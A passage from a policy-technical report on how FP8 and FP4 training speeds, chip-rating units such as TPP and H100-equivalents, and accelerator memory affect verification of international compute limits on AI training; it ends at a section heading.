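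To check the result, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, once in FP8 and once in BF16, and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a difference that DeepSeek attributes to the normal randomness of training. Randomness may not explain all of it. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of two other models three times each and found that the loss varied by less than 0.07%. FP8 may therefore make a model slightly worse, but not by enough to deter a developer in a hurry.

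The time FP8 saved is harder to establish. DeepSeek describes a theoretical doubling in the speed of the multiplications, but that applies to the chip's circuits and not to the whole training run. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on a widely used training software package, reports measured speeds for the same model on three kinds of NVIDIA chip. The H100 figure comes from 1,024 chips training in FP8.

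| Chip | Measured speed (TFLOP/s per chip) | Share of dense 16-bit rate | Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 368 | 37% | 3,490 |
| GB200 | 1,048 | 42% | 1,230 |
| GB300 | 1,233 | 49% | 1,040 |

At these speeds, repeating DeepSeek-V3's training would take about 100 days on 1,024 H100s, about 35 days on 1,024 GB200s, and about 30 days on 1,024 GB300s.

In FP8, the H100 sustained 368 TFLOP/s, slightly less than the 396 assumed in the 16-bit estimate (40% of 989). FP8 probably still helped, because DeepSeek-V3 is hard to train quickly and a 16-bit run would probably have been even slower. The model's experts, the parts of the network that the router divides tokens among, sit on many different chips, and DeepSeek found that communication between them took about as long as the computation. Only a 16-bit run on the same cluster could show how much FP8 helped, so these figures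 are best used as sustained speeds for a demanding model, without further correction for FP8.

### The NVFP4 recipe

Training in 4 bits needs more safeguards than training in 8. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a recipe with several. In its tests, removing any one of them partway through the training of a 12-billion-parameter model made the loss worse.

They kept about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network, where FP4 produces the largest errors in the gradients. When they put every linear layer into FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose sharply instead of continuing to fall. The choice of layers matters as well as their number. A smaller model with 1.2 billion parameters trained stably with the first two and last two blocks of layers in BF16, but not with the first four blocks in BF16. As in DeepSeek's recipe, attention and the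 master copy of the parameters also stayed in longer formats.

The recipe uses random Hadamard transforms to deal with outliers. The software multiplies a group of numbers by a fixed table of positive and negative entries, which spreads a large value across the group. With four numbers, the transform turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, so the scale factor suits all of them. The software transforms both of the tables it is about to multiply, so the transforms cancel out in the product and the answer is unchanged apart from rounding. Random changes of sign prevent regular patterns in the data from lining up with the fixed table and producing new outliers. The recipe applies the transform to groups of 16 numbers, and only when calculating the gradients of the parameters. Using it elsewhere brought no benefit and made the 1.2-billion-parameter model slightly worse.

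The forward and backward passes can also round the same parameter to different values. This happens if the scaling blocks follow the direction in which each pass reads the table of parameters, which is along the rows in the forward pass and along the columns in the backward pass. The gradients then belong to a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. The recipe avoids this by scaling the parameters in square blocks of 16 by 16, which are the same in both directions.

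Finally, the recipe uses stochastic rounding for gradients, which means it rounds them up or down at random. The smallest gradient in the example above became 0.2 after scaling, and ordinary rounding always turns 0.2 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 40% of the time and into 0 the other 60%. The average is still 0.2, so small gradients have the right effect over many steps. Activations and parameters need ordinary rounding, because stochastic rounding adds more error to each number. Using stochastic rounding on either made the smaller model diverge.

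NVIDIA tested the full recipe by training the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. For most of the run, the loss was less than 1% higher in NVFP4 than in FP8. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when NVIDIA reduced the learning rate, the size of the adjustments at each step. The two models performed about equally well on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better in mathematics and worse in programming (56.7% against 59.5%), though NVIDIA suspects the programming gap is noise.

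A developer can close the remaining gap by switching to BF16 for the end of the run. Switching at 8.2 trillion tokens, with 18% of the training left, lowered the loss to match the FP8 model's. Switching only the forward pass at the same point reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and required only about 6% of the total computation to run in BF16.

A developer can compensate for a higher loss by training on more data, but that takes more time. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both 4-bit formats. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 and 2.5% higher in MXFP4. Matching the NVFP4 loss in MXFP4 took 36% more tokens, and so 36% more computation. A party whose chips supported only MXFP4 would lose much of the speed it had gained from 4-bit arithmetic.

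Researchers have tried to describe this trade-off with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Agrusa and colleagues credit one approach to *Quartet*, a study of MXFP4 training. In this approach, rounding errors in the forward pass reduce the effective number of parameters, and systematic errors in the backward pass reduce the effective number of tokens. If both fell by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a run would be equivalent to one with 81% of its nominal computation. Doubling the speed of computation would then let a developer train the same model only about 1.6 times as fast. NVIDIA's report leaves measuring the scaling laws for NVFP4 and MXFP4 to future studies.

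### Newer recipes and larger runs

Agrusa and colleagues compared several newer techniques and combined the best into a recipe called Mosaic. It replaces stochastic rounding with a method that also avoids systematic error in the gradients but adds less noise. For most other numbers, it tries two scale factors on each block and keeps the more accurate one. The team trained two models on a trillion tokens each. A conventional 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training, and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters finished less than 0.81% above. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. The improvement was much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it made little difference to the models' test scores, most of which changed by no more than chance would explain.

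Even the improved recipe needed some layers in BF16. With every linear layer in FP4, the 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. The team also found that the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker ones often looked better at first. A developer therefore cannot safely choose a 4-bit recipe from short trials. A covert programme would have to either copy a published recipe or devote time and chips to long tests.

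Published recipes now cover much larger runs. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses about 12.7 billion for each token, so the run took about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network and the attention layers in BF16. It put one type of layer into MXFP8, an 8-bit format with block scaling, because too many of that layer's values had been rounded to zero in smaller tests.

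Even so, 7% of the model's parameters had gradients of exactly zero by the end of training. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after a trillion tokens, and the number returned to normal when the developers switched back to BF16. They also tried switching the large model to MXFP8 late in training. The loss improved but test scores did not, so they finished the run in NVFP4.

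*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest documented 4-bit training run. The NVIDIA model has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At three points in the run, the developers made a copy of the model, switched it to BF16 and trained it on a further 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit loss was less than 0.4% higher than the BF16 loss. This is a weaker test than training a second model in BF16 from the start, which would have doubled the computation. The gap shrank to 0.03% for the last copy, but this makes FP4 look better than it should, because training was beginning to diverge in both versions by then.

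Training diverged twice. The developers traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. They returned to an earlier copy of the model and restored FP32. They never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that FP4 was not the cause, although the 4-bit training up to that point may have contributed. They went back to 15 trillion tokens, started lowering the learning rate early and shortened the run. Repeating a trillion tokens added about 5% to the work.

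| Run | Main format | FLOP | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below 0.25% to BF16, in two smaller models |
| NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter test | NVFP4 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Slightly above 1.5% to FP8 |
| Mosaic, 8 billion parameters | NVFP4 | 4.8 × 10^22 | Below 1.2% to BF16 |
| Mosaic, mixture of experts | NVFP4 | 1.9 × 10^22 | Below 0.81% to BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 6.6 × 10^24 | Below 0.4% to BF16, in short tests |

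The two Nemotron runs are above 10^24 FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, so a verifier enforcing that limit has to treat 4-bit training as a proven method. The larger run is two thirds of the way to 10^25 FLOP, so reaching that threshold would be a modest extension.

A current frontier run of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP is nearly 40 times the size of the largest of these, and no one has publicly tested 4-bit training at that scale. The divergences show that some problems appear only late in a run or only in larger models. Agrusa and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to larger runs, to models that handle images or sound, and to the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. NVIDIA, which produced or took part in all of the 4-bit runs in the table, has an interest in selling chips with FP4 circuits. It has released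 the models and training recipes so others can check the results, but few organisations could afford to repeat the larger runs.

### Why the run speeds up less than the arithmetic

A short format accelerates only part of each training step. Call the share of the original step time that benefits f, and the speed-up of that part s. If the step took one unit of time before, it now takes (1 − f) for the unchanged part and f ÷ s for the accelerated part. The speed-up of the whole step is therefore

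speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If the arithmetic that benefits from lower precision takes up 70% of a training step's time and runs twice as fast, the step takes 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 of its original time, which makes it 1.54 times as fast. If that arithmetic runs four times as fast, the step takes 0.475 of its original time and is 2.1 times as fast. The speed-up cannot exceed 3.3 however fast the arithmetic gets, because the other 30% of the step takes as long as before.

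| Share of step time accelerated (f) | s = 2 (FP8) | s = 4 (FP4 on B200) | s = 6 (FP4 on B300) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 10 |

The value of f depends on the model, the software and the cluster. The share that doesn't benefit includes attention, updates to the master copy of the parameters, waiting for other chips, and the layers the developer keeps in BF16. If linear layers took 82% of the step time and the developer kept 15% of them in BF16, f would be 0.82 × 0.85, or about 70%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the feed-forward layers, the largest group of linear layers, account for 57% of the computation in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. Their scheme used FP4 only for the forward pass of those layers and FP8 for most of the rest. They estimated that this would cut computing time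 by about 30%, equivalent to a speed-up of 1.4, but the figure is theoretical because they simulated FP4 on chips that did not support it.

Short formats also add work, because the software has to find the largest value in each block, calculate the scale factors, convert the numbers and apply the Hadamard transforms. In NVFP4, finding the factor for a whole table requires an extra pass through the chip's memory. These steps reduce s below the ratio of the peak speeds. NVIDIA's 2025 report focuses on the quality of 4-bit training, not running time, so it gives no measured value of s or f.

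The formula also assumes that the parts of a step happen one after another, but large runs try to compute and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek-V3's training overlapped nearly all of its communication with computation that took about as long. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic alone would then save almost nothing, because the chips would finish computing and wait for data. DeepSeek reduced the problem by sending some activations between chips in FP8, which takes half as much data as BF16.

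A verifier should therefore not multiply a chip's 4-bit peak by the 40% utilisation assumed for 16 bits. Doing so would give a minimum stock of about 360 B200s for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With f at 70%, the formula gives 680, which corresponds to a utilisation of 21% of the 4-bit peak. Raising f from 50% to 90% lowers the number from about 890 to 460. A cautious verifier should plan for the lower end of this range of chip counts, because engineers will keep raising f.

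If the developer switches to BF16 for the last 18% of the run to close the gap in loss, the overall speed-up falls from 2.1 to 1.76 and the minimum stock rises to about 810 B200s. These are probably the better estimates for a party that insists on the same quality as a 16-bit run. Judging by the test scores, many developers would probably not make the switch.

### Which chips benefit

A chip gains speed only from formats that its circuits support. An A100 can simulate FP8 or FP4 by rounding numbers and then multiplying them in 16 bits, as researchers do in experiments, but this takes as long as ordinary 16-bit multiplication. The H100 gains from FP8 but has no FP4 circuits. Blackwell and Rubin chips support both formats.

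Rubin's peak gain is an estimate. NVIDIA claims a fourfold increase in 4-bit training speed. If that increase is relative to the B200, Rubin's 4-bit rate is about nine times its own 16-bit rate, and the formula gives a speed-up of 2.6. The other rows use the peak gains above. Every row assumes that 70% of the training step benefits from lower precision.

| Chip | Shortest format its circuits support | Peak gain over 16 bits | Chips for 10^25 in 90 days, 16 bits | Chips for 10^25 in 90 days, shortest format | Days for 10^26 with 10,000 chips, shortest format |
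|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | BF16 | None | 10,300 | 10,300 | 927 |
| H100 | FP8 | 2 | 3,250 | 2,110 | 190 |
| B200 | FP4 | 4 | 1,430 | 680 | 61 |
| B300 | FP4 | 6 | 1,430 | 600 | 54 |
| Rubin | FP4 | About 9 | 800 | 300 | 27 |

With 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, some chip stocks that would otherwise be too slow could finish a covert training run within the 90-day window. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, these formats cut the time 10,000 B200s need from 129 days to 84 in FP8 and 61 in FP4. H100s would still take more than six months.

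Low-precision formats also widen the performance gap between old and new chips. One B200 does the work of about seven A100s when it trains at 16 bits and about 15 when it trains in FP4. For a Rubin, the ratio rises from 13 to 34. Overlooking a few hundred new chips can therefore matter as much as overlooking ten thousand old ones.

The table slightly understates what the A100 can do. The chip has no FP8 circuits, but it can multiply 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit rate. Agrusa and colleagues list several methods for training language models with 8-bit integers. If one of them worked as well as FP8 in a large run, the minimum stock of A100s would fall from 10,300 to about 6,700. However, integers have a narrower range than floating-point numbers of the same length, which makes outliers harder to handle, and none of the large runs described here used them. A verifier who wants to be cautious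 can use 6,700 as the minimum.

Better training recipes can also speed up chips that are already hidden. Blackwell chips were on sale before NVIDIA published its 4-bit recipe in 2025, so a stock of B200s hidden early would have trained roughly a third faster once its owner moved from FP8 to FP4. It is safer to rate a missing chip by the shortest format its circuits support, even if nobody was using that format for large runs when the chip disappeared.

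## Choosing the unit in which chips and training runs are counted

A treaty has to count both training runs and chips, and no single unit suits both. The safest rule for runs is to count every operation equally, whether it uses 16 bits or 4. A chip's rating should reflect how fast it can train in the best format its circuits support, because a 16-bit rating understates what B300s or Rubins could do in a covert run. The measure in US export law, total processing performance (TPP), corrects only part of this error. The same stock of chips can look nearly twice as large depending on the unit.

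### Runs near the limit

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and two developers each have 143 B200s. At 40% utilisation, the developer who trains in 16 bits reaches the limit after 90 days, and the one who trains in FP4 reaches it after about 43 days. Both runs count the same under a limit in raw FLOP, even though the FP4 run produces a slightly worse model.

The limit treats FP4 and 16-bit runs of the same size alike, so a developer who means to comply gets a better model from its allowance by training in 16 bits. The limit can also ban an FP4 run that teaches its model less than a legal 16-bit run would. If FP4 wasted 19% of the computation, as in the earlier illustration, a banned FP4 run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to only 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 16 bits. This is slightly unfair to the developer, but it errs on the side of caution.

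The speed of the FP4 run is a bigger problem. A violator will choose the faster format, which halves the other parties' warning time, and the FLOP count does not reflect this loss. Whatever unit the limit uses, the parties should assume low-precision speeds when they calculate how quickly they must respond.

Scher and colleagues count a run's FLOP as either the total number of operations or the equivalent number in FP16, whichever is higher. They don't say how to convert. If conversion is proportional to bit length, a 32-bit operation counts as two and a 4-bit operation still counts as one. For runs in 16 bits or fewer, their rule then gives the same total as the AI Office's, which counts all operations equally.

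### Total processing performance

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = dense rate in TFLOP/s × bit length

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, defines TPP in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Datasheets already count each step as two operations, so applying the formula's factor of 2 to a datasheet figure gives twice the correct TPP.

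Three details of the definition matter to a treaty drafter. Only dense rates count. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one, the operation counts as 16-bit. And if a chip has different TPPs in different formats, the highest one counts.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 (integers) | No circuits |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | No circuits |
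| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |

TPP is the same in every format as long as halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. The H100, for example, does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16, on numbers half as long. But the B300's FP4 speed is six times its 16-bit speed, on numbers a quarter as long, so its TPP is 50% higher in FP4. It therefore rates 54,000 under the US definition, although it is no faster than a B200 at 16 bits. Rubin would rate about 144,000 instead of 64,000 if its 4-bit speed is nine times its 16-bit speed, as estimated earlier.

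TPP can mislead even where it is neutral between number formats. A shorter format raises a chip's TPP only if speed rises by a larger factor than the bit length falls, so a B200 without FP4 circuits would have the same TPP as a real one. But a party limited to FP8 would need about 930 B200s to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, compared with 680 in FP4.

The Bureau's strictest export category begins at a TPP of 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4%. It also includes a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 if its silicon area is about 270 square millimetres or less. A rule that applies to chips individually needs a second test like this, because a buyer could otherwise get around it by combining many small chips, but a treaty that adds up the chips in a cluster has less need of one.

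In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to a separate limit on memory speed. The H200, at about 15,830, qualifies easily. The vendor Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X at 1,300 TFLOPS in FP16, a TPP of 20,800, or 1% below the TPP limit. When a chip is this close to the limit, the choice of number format can decide whether it qualifies.

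A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies TPP to whole data centres. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The total can cover several linked sites, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, so the formula appears unchanged. The limit also equals 333 B200s or 222 B300s. At 40% utilisation in 16 bits, 750 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 39 days.

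### One stock in five conventions

H100-equivalents are easier to picture than TPP, but a chip's count depends on the number format used for the comparison. An analyst divides the chip's dense rate by the H100's, which is 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. The B200 and B300 count as about 2.3 H100s in both formats, but the A100, which has no FP8 circuits, falls from 0.32 at 16 bits to 0.16 at 8 bits. It stays at 0.32 if the analyst accepts 8-bit integers as a substitute for FP8.

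The table counts a stock of 10,000 A100s, 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B300s in five ways. "Fastest format" compares operations per second in each chip's shortest floating-point format. "Estimated training speed" uses the minimum stocks from the previous section, which were calculated on the assumption that low precision speeds up 70% of each training step.

| Convention | One A100 | One B200 | One B300 | Whole stock, in H100-equivalents |
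|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 0.32 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6,430 |
| FP8 speed | 0.16 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4,850 |
| Highest TPP | 0.32 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7,560 |
| Fastest format | 0.16 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9,400 |
| Estimated training speed | 0.20 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6,570 |

The 16-bit total is close to the estimate based on training speed only because it overrates the A100s and underrates the B300s, and these errors cancel. For a stock of B300s alone, the 16-bit total would be a third too low. A Rubin counts as 4 H100-equivalents under the 16-bit convention, 9 by highest TPP, and 7 by estimated training speed.

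Published figures follow different conventions. Epoch AI's hardware database lists speeds in several formats, including BF16 and INT8, an 8-bit integer format, so a total drawn from it needs to be labeled with the format used. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a TPP of 15,840. These two definitions agree for an H100 but not for a B300, and their draft does not specify which format's TPP to use.

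This ambiguity affects which chips the treaty covers. The draft requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Seven B300s have a combined 16-bit speed of 15,750 TFLOP/s, just under the limit of 15,840. Measured by highest TPP, they total 378,000, which exceeds the limit of 253,440, and a party could keep only four together without declaring them. Seven B300s training in FP4 would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so neither reading makes a banned run easy. But two governments could disagree in good faith about whether an undeclared cluster was legal.

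Scher and colleagues also estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in about a week. In FP16, that would require more than the chips' peak speed. The estimate works in FP8 at about 50% utilisation, which the draft's cost figures also assume. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the run would take 18 days. The draft thus estimates training time in FP8 but uses a different format to define its unit.

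### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest remedy is to name a format, for example by defining the H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s of dense BF16. Any inspector can then check a rating against a datasheet, and later discoveries about training recipes won't change it. US regulators did something similar for supercomputers in 2006, when they switched to counting 64-bit operations because their old formula overrated machines that worked on short numbers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The 64-bit format best distinguished the machines they wanted to control. For AI, the concern is that a rating will give too little weight to short formats, which make covert training faster. A fixed 16-bit rating would let manufacturers obtain low ratings for chips with modest 16-bit speed and very fast FP4 circuits.

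A drafter could instead weight each operation by its bit length, so that a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. This would put runs in the same unit as TPP and bring the count closer to the time chips spend on the work. However, it would overcorrect, because a developer could perform four times as many operations in FP4 as in 16-bit under the same limit, and each would still contribute most of what a 16-bit operation does to training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* run took about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If 85% of those operations were in FP4 and the rest in BF16, the weighted total would be about 7 × 10^23, and a run well above the threshold of Scher and colleagues' ban would become legal.

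Weighting also makes violations harder to prove. Inspectors can estimate raw FLOP from a model's parameters and training tokens, but a weighted total also depends on which format each layer used. If FP4 operations counted a quarter as much as BF16 ones, a run of 2.5 × 10^24 operations could fall on either side of a weighted limit of 10^24. It would total 9.1 × 10^23 and be legal with 15% of the operations in BF16 and the rest in FP4, but 1.1 × 10^24 and illegal with 25% in BF16. Scher and colleagues' draft would require developers of declared runs to hand over their training code, which would show the formats used. Inspectors who discovered a covert run afterwards might have only the finished model.

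Rating chips by their fastest supported format is the cautious choice for declared chips as well as hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site with B200s cannot account for 10,000 chip-days. That is enough for 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below a limit of 10^24, but about 1.6 × 10^24 in FP4. An inspector who converted chip-days at the 16-bit rate would clear a site that could have exceeded the limit.

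However, peak speeds exaggerate the gain in training speed. Measured by operations per second in its fastest format, a B300 equals nearly seven H100s, about twice its estimated advantage in training. The highest TPP happens to come close to the estimate for the B300 but underrates the B200 by about a quarter. A treaty annex could avoid both errors by rating each chip on a standard training test, run in the chip's best format. There is a precedent in the Bureau's January rule, which requires an independent US laboratory to check a sample from each shipment to confirm the specifications, including TPP. A treaty's laboratory would have to time training as well as check peak speeds, and repeat the test when training recipes improved. Until such ratings exist, the highest TPP is a reasonable substitute when screening chips, but estimates of training time should use the fuller calculation.

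There is precedent for counting chips and training runs in different units. A US rule of January 2025 capped many countries' chip purchases at 790 million TPP, nearly 50,000 H100s according to an expert quoted in the Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) notes that the same rule controlled the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a raw count. The Bureau formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, but its two units had not conflicted, because the caps applied to stocks of chips and the 10^26 threshold to finished runs.

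The last option is to restrict the number formats that monitored chips may use. Article VII of the MIRI draft, in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let inspectors limit numerical precision "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". At a weather-forecasting centre, they might disable the short formats that AI uses and forecasting does not need. The same restriction could slow a party that expelled the inspectors and used its declared chips for a forbidden run. With 10,000 B200s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6 days in FP4 and 13 in 16 bits, so the restriction would give the other parties about an extra week, provided the owner could not quickly lift it.

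However, the restriction does nothing about hidden chips, and it would slow permitted use of existing models, which also benefits from low-precision formats. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the flow of data in and out of groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep fast internal links but have an external connection too slow to share gradients with other groups, as a larger training run requires. The chips could still answer users' questions at full speed in any format. Limits on precision are therefore more useful at sites with no declared AI work, where switching off FP8 and FP4 would disrupt little of the operator's work.

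## Memory per chip and the smallest cluster that can hold a model

A cluster needs enough memory to hold the model it trains and enough speed to finish on time. About 135 H100s or 56 B200s can hold the parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and the data needed to update them. Finishing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits takes about 3,250 H100s or 1,430 B200s, so speed normally determines the minimum number of chips. Memory matters when a party splits its chips into small groups, and in 2026 MIRI proposed a memory limit for that case.

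### What fills the memory

An accelerator keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. During training, the HBM holds the parameters (also called weights), their gradients, the activations and the optimiser state.

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter: the momentum, which averages recent gradients, and the variance, which averages their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, each step computes

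new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × momentum ÷ √variance

Dividing by the square root of the variance keeps parameters with large or erratic gradients from moving too far. It also requires the chips to store two extra numbers for every parameter throughout the run.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds up the memory needed for mixed-precision training, in which chips calculate in 16 bits but update the parameters in 32. The table compares that total with the total for a compressed version from *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

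| Stored for each parameter | Standard (bytes) | With 8-bit states (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight used in calculations | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight | 4 | 1 |
| Momentum | 4 | 1 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 7 |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 GB of memory when its weights are stored in 16 bits, but training it requires 24 GB, not counting activations.

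The 16-byte figure is a convention, and real software can use more. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) also counts a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which brings the total to 20. NVIDIA's Megatron Core software keeps gradients in 32 bits and uses 18 bytes, or 14 if it stores the momentum and variance in BF16.

FlashOptim saves more memory by storing momentum and variance as 8-bit integers, with a shared scale factor for each group of 32 values. Before rounding, it applies a function, such as a square root for the variance, that spreads the values more evenly over the 8-bit levels. Without this step, training diverged. FlashOptim also replaces the 32-bit master copy with an 8-bit correction to the 16-bit weight. If the software applies each gradient as soon as it is ready and then discards it, the total falls to 5 bytes per parameter.

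Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues measured no loss of quality, but their language tests included models with about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Peak memory in the 8-billion-parameter test fell by only 35%, from 175 to 113 GiB, because the method does not compress activations.

Training in FP4 saves much less memory than time. The published recipes keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so shrinking only the working copy from 16 bits per weight to 4.5 lowers total memory from 16 bytes per parameter to about 14.6.

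### The memory floor for a 671-billion-parameter model

At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need about 10.7 terabytes of memory. Dividing that by the memory of one chip gives the number of chips in the smallest cluster that can hold them. This assumes that the software splits this data among the chips without duplicates, as the ZeRO method does. In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip holds a complete copy, which would be impossible for a model this large.

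| Chip | HBM (GB) | Chips needed at 16 bytes | Chips needed at 7 bytes | Time for the 16-byte cluster to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 | 135 | 59 | 19 years |
| H100 | 80 | 135 | 59 | 6 years |
| H200 | 141 | 77 | 34 | 10 years |
| B200 | 192 | 56 | 25 | 6 years |
| B300 | 288 | 38 | 17 | 9 years |
| Rubin | 288 | 38 | 17 | 5 years |

The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. A cluster that can only just hold the model would take years to train it, so a party that gathers enough chips to finish in 90 days will have plenty of memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues similarly calculated in 2019 that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 of the GPUs then available, but that training it could take more than a year.

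The memory sizes for the B200 and B300 come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, which adds up the memory stacks in each package. Less memory is available in practice. NVIDIA's (2026) datasheet for the DGX B200, a server with eight B200s, lists 1,440 GB, or 180 GB per chip. For eight B300s, NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB, or about 262 GB per chip. With these figures, the smallest cluster that can hold the model grows to 60 B200s or 41 B300s.

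Activations raise it much further. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* breaks down the memory that DeepSeek-V3 would need on 256 chips in BF16, before any measures to save space:

| Contents | GB per chip |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 |
| Master weights and optimiser state | 32.1 |
| Activations | 131.0 |
| Total | 199.5 |

The second row supports the standard count. At 32.1 GB on each of 256 chips, the total is 8.2 terabytes, or 12 bytes for each of the 685 billion parameters in NVIDIA's version of the model. But the whole cluster would need 51 terabytes, nearly five times the figure without activations.

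Developers can reduce this memory use considerably. Reordering one calculation saves 26 GB per chip without adding computation. Discarding selected activations and recalculating them later saves another 42 GB for less than 5% more computation, whereas recalculating whole layers would add about 33%. Software can also move data to the server's ordinary memory until the chips need it. In NVIDIA's tests, doing this with DeepSeek-V3's activations lowered memory use by 11% and speed by 1.6%. The minimum memory requirement is therefore flexible, and a party short of HBM can usually reduce its memory use by accepting somewhat slower training.

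NVIDIA's fastest configurations still spread one copy of the model's experts over 512 H100s or 256 GB200s. NVIDIA chose these layouts for speed, so smaller clusters could probably work, but they show how many chips a practical run uses. Both numbers are below the minimum stock for 10^25 FLOP, which is about 2,110 H100s or 680 B200s even in the chips' lowest-precision formats.

The margin is narrower for small runs on the newest chips. By the earlier estimates, 30 Rubins training in FP4 could complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, but holding a 671-billion-parameter model takes 38. Memory would set the minimum number of chips for that model, though not for every model a violator might train. A common rule of thumb is to train a conventional model on 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 10^24 FLOP suits a model with about 91 billion parameters, which fits on six Rubins, not counting memory for activations.

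Under the same rule, a run with ten times the computation trains a model with only about three times as many parameters, because the extra computation goes into both a larger model and more data. The minimum number of chips needed to hold the model rises about threefold, while the number needed to finish on time rises tenfold. Memory is therefore even less likely to be the constraint in frontier runs.

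### A memory limit for small clusters

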